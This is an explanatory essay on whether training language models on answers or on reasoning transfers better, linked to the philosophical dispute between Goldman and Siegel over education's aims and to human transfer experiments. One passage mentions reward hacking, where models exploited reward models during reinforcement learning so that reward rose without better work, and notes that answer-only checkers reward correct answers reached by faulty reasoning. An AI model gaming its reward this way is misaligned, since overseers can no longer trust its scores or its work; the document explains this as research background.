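# Training language models on correct answers or on reasoning, and which transfers to new questions

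## How language models are trained on answers and on reasoning

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Once a model can write fluently, its developers train it further to solve problems, using either correct answers or the reasoning that leads to them. For example, suppose a problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he changes his mask twice on every outing and goes out three times a day. The developers could train the model on the answer, 12, or on the reasoning that he uses 2 × 3 = 6 masks a day and therefore 12 over two days.

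A developer can get four different training signals out of this problem.

1. The developer pairs the question with the text "12" and trains the model to reproduce it. The model gets the right answer and no hint of where it came from.
2. The developer pairs the question with the whole solution and trains the model to reproduce all of it, including "2 × 3 = 6".
3. The developer gives the model nothing to copy. The model writes several attempts of its own, a program compares the last number in each with 12, and training makes the matching attempts more likely.
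4. The model again writes its own attempts, but a grader scores every line. An attempt that starts with 2 × 3 = 6 and then slips to 6 × 2 = 14 earns credit for its first line and none for its second.

People describe both the first method and the third as training on answers, since both need only the number 12 from the developer. But they teach the model very different things. In the first, the model imitates the bare answer, so it learns to write "12" straight after the question. In the third, the model is rewarded for the answer but never given "12" as text to copy, so it has to find some way to reach it, whether sound or not.

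### Learning by imitation

All four methods start from a pretrained model, which has learned to predict the next token in a very large amount of text (up to 36 trillion tokens for the Qwen models, a Chinese family that many of the experiments use). The AI company Thinking Machines, in *On-Policy Distillation*, credits pretraining with a model's language ability, general knowledge and broad reasoning. The pretraining text also includes a great deal of arithmetic, some of it with solutions.

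Imitating the answer and imitating the solution are both supervised fine-tuning (SFT): the model learns to reproduce a given target text. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, write the quantity that SFT minimises, its loss, as follows. For a question $X$ and a target text $Y$ of $T$ tokens, it is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(Y_t \mid X, Y_{<t}),$$

averaged over the training examples. $P(Y_t \mid X, Y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, having read the question and the target text up to that point. Suppose the target is the single token "12" and the model gives it a probability of 0.1. The loss is −log 0.1, about 2.3. Training adjusts the model until the probability is, say, 0.9, and the loss falls to about 0.1. With a full solution as the target, the same sum runs over every token of the working, so the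 model also pays for being surprised by "2 × 3".

The mask problem comes from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), an early comparison of these methods from DeepMind, used the same collection. By the paper's count, a final answer provides one to four tokens of supervision per question, while a written solution provides hundreds. The paper calls the written steps, up to and including the answer, a reasoning trace.

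People wrote the reasoning traces in GSM8K, but a stronger model can also write them. Hou and colleagues had a larger model attempt each question up to 128 times and kept one attempt whose final answer was right. The student model then learns from reasoning that nobody has checked beyond the final answer.

A model trained only to imitate flawless solutions gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes, so after one early mistake it can drift further and further from anything it saw in training. Thinking Machines compares this to a novice learning chess by watching a grandmaster, who makes superb moves in positions the novice will rarely reach.

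### Learning by reward

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model trains on text that it writes itself. The best-known recipe with automatically checked answers comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), published by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. It had to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, so that a simple program could compare it with the correct one. For programming problems, the program ran the code against test cases. A second reward, of equal weight, went to attempts that put the reasoning and the answer in their proper places. The scoring did not measure the quality of the reasoning.

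A score of 1 or 0 does not yet tell the training procedure how far to move the model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier DeepSeek paper, introduced the rule that many later experiments use, under the name group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It compares each attempt with the others at the same question. If $r_i$ is the score of attempt $i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)},$$

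where $G$ is the number of attempts in the group and std is their standard deviation. An attempt that beats the group's average has a positive advantage, and training makes its tokens more likely. A negative advantage makes them less likely. Rare successes count for more: if one attempt in 16 is right, its advantage is about 3.9, and each of the 15 failures gets about −0.26. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore depends on questions that the model already gets right some of the time.

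The formula has no term for position within an attempt, so training raises or lowers the probability of every token in an attempt together. A theorem in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that when one good step in the middle produces the right answer, the preamble and filler around it get the same reinforcement as that step. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* that when a solution sets the problem up correctly but makes an error on the last line, training penalizes the good steps as well as the bad one.

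Rewarding only the final answer can still teach individual steps, because much of the misplaced credit cancels out over many attempts. Writing 2 × 3 = 6 leads to 12 more often than writing 2 + 3 = 5 does, so over time training reinforces it more often than it discourages it. But averaging cannot remove errors that leave the final answer correct. One of the models that Uesato and colleagues trained on final answers correctly worked out that the man uses six masks a day. It then wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", that there are "2 days in a day", and that the total is 12. They picked this example because it was bad, but it is real model output, and a checker that reads only the last number would give full marks to such a lucky answer, meaning a correct final answer reached by faulty reasoning.

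### Scoring the steps

An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, while a process reward depends on whether the intermediate steps are correct. *DeepSeekMath* gives a version of GRPO for each. The process-reward version normalises the step scores across the whole group of attempts, then gives each token the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later steps. The table applies both methods to four attempts at the mask problem, the last of which is the lucky answer, shortened. A step counts as correct only if everything up to that point is correct.

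| Attempt | Outcome reward | Advantage of every token | Process rewards | Advantage, first step | Advantage, second step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 3 = 6; 6 × 2 = 12 | 1 | +1 | 1, 1 | +2 | +1 |
| 2 × 3 = 6; 6 × 2 = 14 | 0 | −1 | 1, 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 + 3 = 5; 5 × 2 = 10 | 0 | −1 | 0, 0 | −2 | −1 |
| 2 × 3 = 6; "2 days in a day", so 6 × 2 = 12 | 1 | +1 | 1, 0 | 0 | −1 |

The outcome reward gives the first and last attempts the same score, while the process reward distinguishes between them. The process reward also stops penalizing the sound first line of the second attempt, though it does not encourage it.

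A short program can check a final answer, but judging reasoning takes a person or some automatic substitute, and there is too much reasoning for people to read it all. Developers therefore often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the scores. Uesato and colleagues built two kinds, which both judge a solution after each step but learned from different labels. For the outcome-supervised reward model, the label on every step records whether the whole attempt ended in the right answer, so the model's judgement halfway through a solution estimates the chance of reaching that answer. For the process-supervised reward model, the label records whether the steps so far are correct, according to human annotators. In the lucky mask answer, both steps are labelled "correct" under outcome supervision, but the second is labelled "incorrect" under process supervision.

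*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, uses the term "outcome reward model" more loosely, for any model that scores a complete response, including models that predict which of two replies a person would prefer. A reward model can also be used after training to pick the best of many attempts, which changes the test score without changing the model that wrote them. DeepSeek left reward models out of its reasoning training because it had seen models exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning (RL), a failure known as reward hacking, in which the reward rises but the work does not improve.

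*DeepSeekMath* describes SFT and RL as versions of one operation, which raises or lowers the probability of each token in a text according to a weight. SFT uses text from outside the model and gives every token a weight of 1, while RL uses text the model generated, with weights that come from the rewards and can be negative. An experiment that compares SFT with RL therefore changes both the source of the text and the weighting, unless it is designed to hold one of them constant.

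### Familiar and unfamiliar problems

A test is in-distribution if its problems are of the same kind as those in training, and out-of-distribution otherwise. Uesato and colleagues trained on GSM8K problems. Their in-distribution test was 1,319 GSM8K problems held out from training, and their out-of-distribution test was the pre-algebra part of MATH, a harder collection written by different people.

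Experimenters decide how different a test must be from the training problems to count as out-of-distribution. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) applies the term to harder problems of the same type, and measures the gap between a model's accuracy at the difficulty levels it trained on and its accuracy at harder ones. Hou and colleagues trained on mathematics and tested on twelve sets of tasks outside mathematics, including science questions and action planning. A method could easily achieve near transfer (success on the first kind of test) without far transfer (success on the second), or the reverse.

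A model can get familiar problems right in more than one way. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) compares a hypothetical model that has seen three school word problems with one that has seen 10,000. The first may still have to work out its fourth problem, while the second may answer its 10,001st by completing a pattern. If both answers are correct, they get the same score.

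Sometimes a model's training data included the test question. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model with a strong record in mathematics, only the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a standard test. The model reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly. On a newer set of problems, from May 2025, it completed none. High marks on MATH-500 are therefore weak evidence that this model can do the mathematics. To test it on questions that could not have been in its training data, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions. The model's accuracy on these fell steadily as the number of steps grew, as accuracy in calculation tends to do.

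Another approach is to alter a familiar problem slightly and test whether the model adjusts its answer. In an old riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that his horse is named Friday. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) removed the trick from 30 such riddles, so that the cowboy, for instance, leaves on Monday. Nine models averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones, while a hundred human adults averaged 50.5% and 80.5%. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and to get the altered version wrong. The models had to answer at once, with a one-sentence explanation and no extended reasoning, so the result may not hold when they work through a problem.

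A language model can use both memory and reasoning to reach one correct answer. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) replaced the names, dates and figures in Wikipedia passages with invented ones, then asked questions that a reader could answer from the passage alone. All nine models tested did worse on reasoning questions whose answers changed with the invented details, and the largest drop on any one type of question was 15.7 percentage points. But when the models failed, they rarely gave the real-world answer, so they were not recalling it instead of reasoning. Familiar material seems to have improved the reasoning itself.

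Tests like these help show which training carries over to new problems, but not what training should aim at. Philosophers of education have long argued about whether teaching should aim at true belief or at the ability to reason. For models, the right aim depends partly on the use. Uesato and colleagues contrast computer chip layout, where measurements of power and area can settle whether a design is good, with tutoring, where the pupil needs the steps and a right answer with garbled working may do harm. Choosing an aim does not determine the training method. A developer who cares only about right answers may still do best to train on reasoning, if that produces more right answers on new problems. One who wants sound reasoning for its own sake may find that rewarding answers produces most of it with less effort.

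## The dispute over whether education aims at true belief or at critical thinking

The dispute goes back to a puzzle in Plato's *Meno* about why knowledge is worth more than a correct opinion. Socrates asks Meno to imagine two guides to the town of Larissa, one who knows the way and one who has never been there but has a correct opinion about which road to take. Either guide will get a traveller there, so Meno wonders why anyone should prize knowledge more.

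Socrates answers with a legend about the sculptor Daedalus, whose statues ran away unless someone tied them down. He says true opinions are also valuable while they stay, but they tend to slip out of the mind until a person ties them down by working out why they are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* illustrates this with a road to Larissa that at first seems to lead the wrong way. A traveller with only a correct opinion might lose confidence and turn back, while one who knows the way is more likely to keep going.

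Later in the dialogue, Socrates suggests that statesmen such as Themistocles could not make other people like themselves because they governed by correct opinion and not by knowledge. Their opinions were good enough for their own decisions but gave them nothing to teach.

### Goldman's veritism

The American philosopher Alvin Goldman sided with true belief in *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999), where he asks how well science, law, democracy, education and other practices lead people to true beliefs. His view, veritism, is that true belief is the fundamental epistemic aim and that reasoning skill is valuable as a means to it. His chapter on education, quoted at length in Siegel's *Truth, Thinking, Testimony and Trust* (2003), compares education with science. Science seeks knowledge that is new to humankind, while education seeks knowledge that is new to the learner. Goldman uses "knowledge"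 here to mean true belief, whether or not the learner has reasons for it.

He qualifies this in two ways. Some education, such as studio art and musical performance, aims mainly at something other than true belief. And the value of a true belief depends on whether anyone has an interest in the question, so a pupil gains nothing by learning the number of grains of sand on some beach.

Goldman favours teaching pupils to reason, although veritism can sound like a defence of rote learning. He lists skills for independent learning among the things schools should develop, and calls critical thinking "a crucial skill". Harvey Siegel, a philosopher at the University of Miami and his main opponent in this dispute, wrote that Goldman's remarks on critical thinking should please any advocate of it. In practice, the two men might favour much the same lessons.

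They disagree about why the lessons in reasoning matter. Goldman thinks they matter because good reasoning makes true beliefs more likely. This fits reliabilism, his theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that produces more true beliefs than false ones.

Siegel defines critical thinking as the ability to assess reasons well and the disposition to be guided by them. A student who can see that an argument is bad but still believes its conclusion because of that argument has the ability without the disposition. Siegel also leans towards a different theory of justification, evidentialism, which holds that a belief is justified to the extent that the believer's evidence supports it.

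Siegel's position has changed. In his 2003 conference text, he held that the crucial epistemic aim of education is not truth but rational belief, the kind that critical thinking produces and sustains. In a 2005 article with the same title, he wrote that education should foster "not (just) true belief, but (also)" critical thinking and rational belief. The later view is pluralist, since it gives education more than one fundamental aim, and it is easier to defend. Both views require Siegel to show that critical thinking is worth something apart from the truths it leads to, but the 2003 view also requires him to show that true belief is not itself a fundamental aim.

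Marabini and Moretti (2019) examine the 2005 article most closely, in *Goldman and Siegel on the epistemic aims of education*. They find Siegel's position more plausible than Goldman's but think none of Siegel's arguments for it succeeds as it stands.

### Would veritism allow indoctrination?

One of Siegel's arguments concerns methods that nearly everyone thinks teachers should not use.

1. If true belief were the only fundamental aim of education, teachers would be free to use any method that produced it.
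2. Brainwashing, indoctrination, deception and drugs could all produce true beliefs.
3. Teachers are not free to use these methods.
4. Therefore true belief is not the only fundamental aim of education.

Marabini and Moretti doubt the first premise. A teacher can have moral reasons not to brainwash pupils, whatever education is for, just as a charity whose only aim was to feed the hungry would still have no right to steal food. Deception also works against the veritist's own aim, because a teacher who invents evidence for a true conclusion gets the pupils to believe the false evidence as well. Marabini and Moretti also suggest that people might accept a drug that helped students learn large amounts of numerical data, if it existed.

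A related argument starts from the fact that teachers want pupils to believe true things for good reasons. Siegel explains this by treating rational belief as a fundamental aim in itself. But a veritist can explain it too. As Socrates noticed, people hold on to a truth better when they know why it is true, and pupils who learn the reasons also get practice at finding other truths.

Marabini and Moretti think the two arguments are stronger together. If rational belief is a fundamental aim of education, that alone explains both why teachers give reasons and why they should not brainwash students. The veritist needs several explanations, some moral and some psychological. Siegel told them he had intended a combined argument like this all along.

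The gain in simplicity seems small, though, because the veritist is only using explanations that everyone already has. Brainwashing is wrong outside school too, so both sides need a moral objection to it anyway. And if reasons help people remember things, they do so whatever education aims at.

### Can anyone aim at truth directly?

In the 2003 text, Siegel argues mainly from human fallibility. Almost no method guarantees the truth, and even observation and deduction sometimes go wrong. Teachers can therefore only pass on what people currently take to be true, and students have to weigh the reasons to find out whether it is true. Following the philosopher Israel Scheffler, Siegel says students should learn "to estimate the truth responsibly". Doing so is critical thinking, so he concludes that critical thinking is the basic aim of education.

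When Siegel discussed an earlier version with other philosophers, someone objected that critical thinking is fallible too. He agreed, but thought this supported his case because students need to become good at judging if no method is certain. He also admits that Goldman could accept the argument up to this point. Even if reasoning is the only way to reach the truth, it may be valuable only for that purpose.

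Marabini and Moretti make the same point with the example of a fire brigade. The only ways to put out a fire are to remove its oxygen, its fuel or its heat. It does not follow that removing oxygen is one of the ultimate aims of a fire brigade, alongside putting out fires.

Siegel quotes several philosophers who agree that people have no direct access to truth, but one of the quotations seems to help Goldman. Laurence BonJour writes that justification would have little significance if people could simply choose to believe the truth. On that view, people could do without justification if they had the truth some other way, as one would expect if justification is a means to truth.

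In correspondence with Marabini and Moretti, Siegel denied assuming that the only means to an aim must itself be an aim. He argued that teachers and students can't control whether a well-judged belief is true, so education succeeds if students judge well. Marabini and Moretti reply that true belief would then not be a fundamental aim, which contradicts the 2005 article. The claim fits the 2003 text better, where Siegel writes that in an important sense truth "drops out" as an epistemic aim of education.

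But the standard for doing a job well may differ from the job's purpose. A doctor who gives the right treatment has done well even if the patient dies, though the treatment was meant to cure the patient. Likewise, a teacher may deserve full credit for students who reason carefully to a false conclusion, even if the purpose of teaching them to reason was to help them find the truth. The fallibility argument gives a good reason to judge teachers by how well their students reason, but it does not show that good reasoning is valuable for its own sake.

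### Maria and Mario

To show that, Siegel needs a case where the belief's truth makes no difference. His 2003 text compares a student who reasons well but reaches a false belief with one who reaches a true belief by luck. He says teachers think more highly of the student who reasoned well. The philosopher Tim Black objected that they may do so only because good reasoning usually leads to the truth. Siegel conceded that Black might well be right.

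The 2005 article has a better-controlled version. Maria and Mario give the same answer on an exam, but Maria reached it by critical thinking and Mario by luck. Siegel says any teacher will agree that Maria's belief is more valuable epistemically than Mario's if the answer is true, and will still rank hers higher if it is false. Since the two beliefs differ only in the thinking behind them, Siegel concludes that rational belief has some value apart from being a means to truth.

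A veritist might want to answer that Maria's reasoning is valuable because reasoning tends to lead to the truth. But this runs into what philosophers call the swamping problem. Linda Zagzebski explains it with a cup of coffee. A coffee machine that reliably makes good coffee is a useful thing to own. But once there is a good cup of coffee on the table, it is no better for having come from a reliable machine. Olsson (2009), in *In Defense of the Conditional Probability Solution to the Swamping Problem*, sets out the corresponding argument about belief:

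1. Knowledge is true belief that a reliable process has produced.
2. If a belief is already true, the fact that a reliable process produced it does not make it more valuable.
3. Therefore knowledge is no more valuable than true belief from an unreliable process.

The second premise rests on veritism. If true belief is all that matters, and Maria and Mario both have it, it is hard to see what Maria's reasoning can add. The value of the truth "swamps" the value of the reasoning. Philosophers first raised this problem against reliabilism, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it affects any view on which truth is the fundamental epistemic good.

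Siegel's false case relies on a counterpart to this principle, which says that a means also adds no value if it has failed to produce what it was for. J. Adam Carter and Benjamin Jarvis argue that anyone who accepts the swamping principle should accept this counterpart, and that the two together, along with some other plausible premises, imply that justification never makes a belief epistemically more valuable. They find this conclusion so hard to accept that they doubt the swamping principle itself. Siegel can instead avoid the conclusion by denying that justification is valuable only as a means.

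### Value as a sign of ability

Marabini and Moretti suggest another defence for the veritist, who could value Maria's belief for what it indicates. A doctor may call an X-ray good for the same reason, although the picture does nothing to make the patient healthy. Maria's belief indicates that she can think critically, and critical thinking will lead her to other true beliefs. This defence works whether her present answer is true or false.

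Siegel objects that the reply comes close to the claim that critical thinking is a sign of critical thinking. Marabini and Moretti answer that the reply is informative because a single well-reasoned belief is evidence of a general ability and inclination to reason well.

Goldman and Olsson (2009), in *Reliabilism and the Value of Knowledge*, had already proposed a solution of this kind to the swamping problem. In the notation that Olsson discusses, their central claim is

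$$P(F \mid \text{S knows that } p) > P(F \mid \text{S merely truly believes that } p),$$

where $F$ stands for future true beliefs of a similar kind. In other words, people who know something, in the reliabilist's sense, are more likely to get similar questions right later than people who merely happen to be right.

The claim depends on four conditions, which Olsson thinks normally hold. Similar problems tend to come up again. A method someone has used once tends to be available the next time. People tend to keep using a method that has given them no trouble. A method that has been reliable is likely to remain so.

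Olsson returns to the road to Larissa and gives it three junctions. At the first, a traveller asks a local man for directions, and the man correctly says to go right and offers to come along for the rest of the journey. He may have a reliable way of finding the road, such as a map, or he may have made a lucky guess. His advice at the first junction is true either way. Suppose, though, that a guide with a map is right 90% of the time and one who guesses is right 50% of the time. The chance of taking the correct road at both remaining junctions is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 with the first guide and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 with the second. If a friend told the traveller that the guide was guessing, he would have good reason to refuse the offer.

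On this account, a belief can have value both because it is true and because it indicates further true beliefs. Whether Maria and Mario are both right or both wrong, their beliefs are equal in truth, but Maria's is the better indicator of further true beliefs. The veritist can therefore agree with both judgements that Siegel attributes to teachers. Olsson adds that a false belief is a somewhat weaker indicator, because people are less likely to reuse a method that gave them a false result.

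Erik Carlson objected to this solution because people might have a reliable method available without having used it on this occasion. Mario, for instance, might be an excellent reasoner who ran out of time and guessed. Olsson replies that what people actually did is a better guide to what they will do next than whether they have a reliable method available. This is plausible when the teacher does not know the student. But suppose the teacher has seen Mario's work all year and knows that he reasons as well as Maria. The teacher can then infer very little from his guess about the answers he will give in future. If the teacher still thinks that Maria's answer is better, the veritist needs some other explanation.

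Marabini and Moretti offer a more extreme case, meant to rule out the sign reply altogether. Maria and Mario have unknowingly spent their lives in the Matrix, a computer-generated world, so most of their beliefs about the world are false however carefully they reason. In an exam at their virtual school, they give the same false answer, Maria through critical thinking and Mario by guessing. Her belief is neither a means to true beliefs nor a sign that she will form more of them. Marabini and Moretti think that teachers would still value her belief more than Mario's, and that this strongly suggests that rational belief is an aim in itself.

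Luke Buckland has the opposite intuition about a similar case. He argues that if students learned nothing but false beliefs, education would not have achieved any important epistemic end, even if the students could justify every one of them. Marabini and Moretti answer that Maria still seems better off than Mario. Both intuitions could be right, since one state can be better than another without being an aim of education.

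Pritchard's *In Defence of Veritism* (2021) answers a related argument from John Greco, who holds that justified belief is a fundamental good. Pritchard points out that even reliabilists can judge a deceived person's methods by how reliable they are in normal worlds. He adds that deceived people who reason well are still doing their best to find the truth, so someone may admire them out of concern for truth.

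It is also doubtful that intuitions about the Matrix can show much. Teachers have learned to value reasoning in a world where it usually works. If they still value it in an imaginary world where it never does, the reason may be that reasoning is valuable in itself, or that they cannot easily set aside a lifelong habit of judgement. In *Justified belief as an epistemic aim of education*, Pfister (2024) defends one of Siegel's arguments against Marabini and Moretti, raises doubts about one of theirs, and gives a further argument against Goldman.

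### Trust in teachers

Goldman has another reason to doubt that critical thinking is fundamental. Much of what teachers say has to come without supporting evidence, because a teacher can give a reason for a claim, and a reason for that reason, but must stop somewhere. Goldman thinks schools can reasonably expect students to take some of this on trust.

An advocate of critical thinking might reply that students should believe a teacher only if they have good independent reasons to trust the teacher. Goldman argues that this requirement leads to reductionism about testimony. Reductionists hold that people are justified in believing what they are told only if their reasons for trust rest entirely on sources such as their own perception and memory, and not on other testimony. He doubts this view because people learn so much of what they know about speakers' reliability from other speakers.

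Siegel grants the point for very young children, who cannot check what adults say until they have learned some basic facts and concepts. This seems to create a problem for him, since children would then have to be indoctrinated into critical thinking. He answers with Thomas F. Green's distinction between styles of belief. Indoctrinated people hold their beliefs in a way that prevents them from evaluating those beliefs critically. Children can accept something on trust and remain open to questioning it later, in which case they have not been indoctrinated.

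According to Siegel, older students nearly always have their own reasons to trust a teacher. They can see that the teacher has academic credentials and that other adults treat the teacher as an expert. In an algebra class, they can watch the teacher answer questions and talk without preparation about points that come up. Young children can sometimes have such reasons too. When Siegel's daughter was in first grade, her teacher taught the class a trick for adding nines. The daughter could see that the trick gave the right answers, which gave her a reason to trust the teacher about arithmetic.

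Marabini and Moretti doubt that these reasons are free of testimony, because students have to learn from other people what an academic credential is and why it matters. They suggest that Siegel give up reductionism but keep the requirement of independent reasons. What one teacher says about another can be an independent reason to trust the second, even though it is testimony. To avoid an endless chain of teachers vouching for one another, they appeal to coherentism, the view that a belief is justified by how well it fits with a person's other beliefs.

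In a 2006 article about what schools should teach, Goldman moved closer to Siegel's view by accepting that education aims at justified true belief. But he thought this justification was easy to get, because students are justified in believing what their teachers say without further evidence that those teachers are reliable.

A student can therefore have justified beliefs about a subject without thinking critically about it. For example, a student who has excellent reasons to trust the algebra teacher is justified in believing a formula, even with no idea why it works. Siegel's examples mostly show that students can assess their teachers, but his daughter went further because she could see for herself that the trick worked.

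### Reaching the truth by one's own ability

Some philosophers think that Goldman and Siegel are both wrong to separate truth from reasoning. In *Social epistemology and the aim(s) of education*, Buckland (2016) argues that education has a single aim, knowledge in the strong sense, which requires more than true belief. On this view, Goldman asks for too little and Siegel fails to recognise that truth is necessary. But Siegel had written in 2004 that education falls short if it produces true beliefs without supporting reasons or well-supported false beliefs. The remaining disagreement is partly about whether to call truth and good reasons two aims or two parts of one.

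In *What Are the Aims of Education?* (2005), Frederick Schmitt argues that the only ultimate aims common to every kind of education are empty ones, such as improving the student's cognition. For a liberal arts education, he proposes justified belief rather than true belief as the main cognitive aim.

Ernest Sosa keeps truth as the aim but thinks it also matters how a person reaches it. In a passage that Pritchard quotes, he contrasts a contestant, who can win with a correct guess, with an oncologist, who should reach the right diagnosis through competence. Sosa calls this "truth through competence". He also imagines someone brainwashed into believing the contents of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. This person has many true beliefs, but Sosa thinks something is missing, even from a purely epistemic point of view.

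Other philosophers, including Greco and Wayne Riggs, describe what is missing in terms of credit. They hold that people who know something deserve credit for getting it right, as Maria does and Mario does not. If this is correct, beliefs differ from cups of coffee, because where a belief came from can affect its value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a dress that belonged to Princess Diana, which people value more than an exact copy. Jason Baehr objects that the credit account gives grounds for denying that knowledge is worth more than true belief.

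Pritchard agrees with Sosa about the encyclopedia but thinks that veritism can explain it. A veritist can aim to grasp what the world is fundamentally like rather than to hold as many true beliefs as possible, and a person who wakes up with thousands of unexplained beliefs does not yet have that grasp. Such a person should try to verify the beliefs and find out where they came from. Similarly, studying neuroscience usually gives a better understanding of it than memorising a textbook does. Pritchard allows that reaching the truth by one's own efforts can also have value as an achievement, but he regards that value as ethical, not epistemic.

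This version of veritism may no longer conflict with Siegel's view in any way that would matter to a teacher. Goldman's original version implies that a lucky true belief achieves the basic aim of education. In the new version the aim is understanding, so a lucky answer like Mario's does not achieve it, and the two sides disagree only about whether understanding is valuable because of its relation to truth.

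Pritchard applies his view to schools in *Epistemic Virtue and the Epistemology of Education* (2013). He argues that education may begin by getting pupils to the right answers but should move on to developing their ability to reach answers for themselves. Pupils can therefore start by trusting a teacher, as when a child learns the multiplication tables and only later sees why they are correct.

Siegel would add that education shapes character as well as belief. He wants students to take other people's reasons seriously, reconsider their own beliefs and judge independently. He thinks veritism is too narrow to explain why this matters. These are serious reasons to teach critical thinking, but many of them are moral. Goldman's claim is only about education's epistemic aim, so he could accept them without giving up veritism.

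Goldman and Siegel agree that students will need to reason about questions no one has yet asked them. Standley (2025), in *On the Special Epistemic Obligations of the Educator*, describes a teacher who crams pupils with the answers to a fixed set of questions. The pupils can recite every answer but may be unable to work out answers to different questions on the same subject. Standley compares them to someone who has the coordinates of a place but no idea how to get there. For Goldman, these pupils will miss many truths they could otherwise have found. For Siegel, they also lack something worth having even if it led them to no further truths. Both would want the teacher to do more than supply answers, but experiments with pupils are needed to find out which kind of teaching prepares them for new questions.

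## What studies of human learners show about transfer

Psychologists call it transfer when something a person learned on one problem helps with another. Transfer is near if the two problems are alike, as when a mechanic repairs a new model of car that works much like the old one. It is far if they seem to have little in common, as when a chess player applies a principle of the game to politics. Pupils who have crammed answers to a fixed set of questions may fail even at near transfer.

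Researchers have argued for about a century over how common far transfer is. Some of those cited in *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* find hardly any evidence of it, while others think it is everywhere if one knows where to look. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, attribute the lack of progress to comparisons between unlike cases, and list nine dimensions on which cases can differ. Three concern what the person learned: whether it is a specific procedure or a general principle, whether the test measures speed, accuracy or a better approach, and whether the person has to remember unprompted that it applies. The other six concern how far the new situation is from the old one in subject, place, time, purpose, social setting and form (writing or speech, for example). A pupil who learns a method in science and uses it an hour later in history, in the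 same classroom, has transferred it to a distant subject but a nearby time and place. Barnett and Ceci conclude that looking for a single figure for the size of far transfer is a mistake.

The terms "teaching answers" and "teaching reasoning" are vague because a teacher makes at least three separate choices: whether to teach facts or procedures for working things out, whether to tell pupils these or let them discover them, and whether to teach something that applies to one subject or to many. For example, a teacher can tell pupils a general method of reasoning or let them discover an isolated fact on their own.

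### Learning answers and learning principles

Around 1900, many educators believed that studying subjects such as Latin and geometry strengthened general powers of the mind, including attention and observation. Thorndike and Woodworth tested this idea in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901) by measuring people's performance on one task, training them on another and then measuring the first again. In one experiment, people practised going through a page and marking every word with both an *e* and an *s*.

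In another experiment, Thorndike and Woodworth asked six people to estimate the areas of paper shapes. The six then practised on rectangles of between 10 and 100 square centimetres, guessing each area and checking the true figure, for a thousand trials or more. Nobody taught them a method, so they had only the correct answers to learn from. One of them, E. B., ended with an average error of 0.4 square centimetres on the practice rectangles. E. B. then estimated the original shapes again, without seeing the true areas. E. B.'s average error had fallen from 9.8 square centimetres before training to 4.1 on rectangles of the practised shape, and from 10.5 to 7.9 on triangles, circles and other shapes. Two of the six got worse at the other shapes.

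Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice probably spreads from one task to another only where the two share "identical elements". The person who improved most on the unpractised shapes cut their average error from 28.0 to 5.2. They had noticed that they tended to err in one direction and learned to allow for it, which helps with triangles as much as with rectangles. The experiment was very small and had no untrained group for comparison, so it is weak evidence about how much transfer to expect in general. But it shows that a person can become very accurate on one set of questions and remain fairly poor on others that look closely related.

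*Refraction of light in water* (Glessmer, 2016), relying on Barnett and Ceci's summary, describes an experiment that Charles Judd published in 1908. Children practiced throwing darts at a target under water, and half of them also learned about refraction, the bending of light that makes the target appear to be somewhere else. Both groups did equally well during practice, but when Judd changed the depth of the water, the children who understood refraction did much better. Practice alone can teach a child how far to aim from where the target seems to be, but that distance is right for only one depth. A child who understands refraction can expect the distance to change. In 1941 Gordon Hendrickson and William Schroeder repeated the experiment with boys who fired air guns at an underwater target, and the boys who had read an explanation of refraction again did better.

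Judd's lesson partly fits both sides of the philosophers' dispute. The children accepted a true belief, the principle of refraction, from a teacher, as Goldman would allow. The principle also gave them a reason for aiming where they did, as Siegel would want.

### Failing to notice that old knowledge applies

People who know a useful principle may not think to use it. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, studied this with a puzzle about a doctor who wants to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. The doctor can solve the problem by aiming several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once.

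Before attempting the puzzle, some students read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on every road will explode under a large force, so he sends small groups down different roads to arrive together. When students could reread this story and knew that it might help, 76% of them proposed the converging rays, compared with 8% of students who had read no story. Among students who read a version in which the general divides his army in the same way, but for a parade, 49% found the solution.

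Gick and Holyoak then made the connection less obvious. Students memorised the fortress story and two irrelevant ones for what they were told was a recall test, then tried the tumour puzzle. Of the 12 students told that one of the stories might help, 11 solved it. Only 3 of the 15 without a hint did, and Gick and Holyoak suspected that only one of those three had noticed the similarity. The two groups remembered the story equally well.

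The effect of the hint seems robust. Bauernschmidt replicated it in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*. In Pedone's (2001) summary of Gick and Holyoak's experiments, typically about 10% of people find the solution with no story, about 30% find it after reading a very different story, and roughly another 50% find it after a hint.

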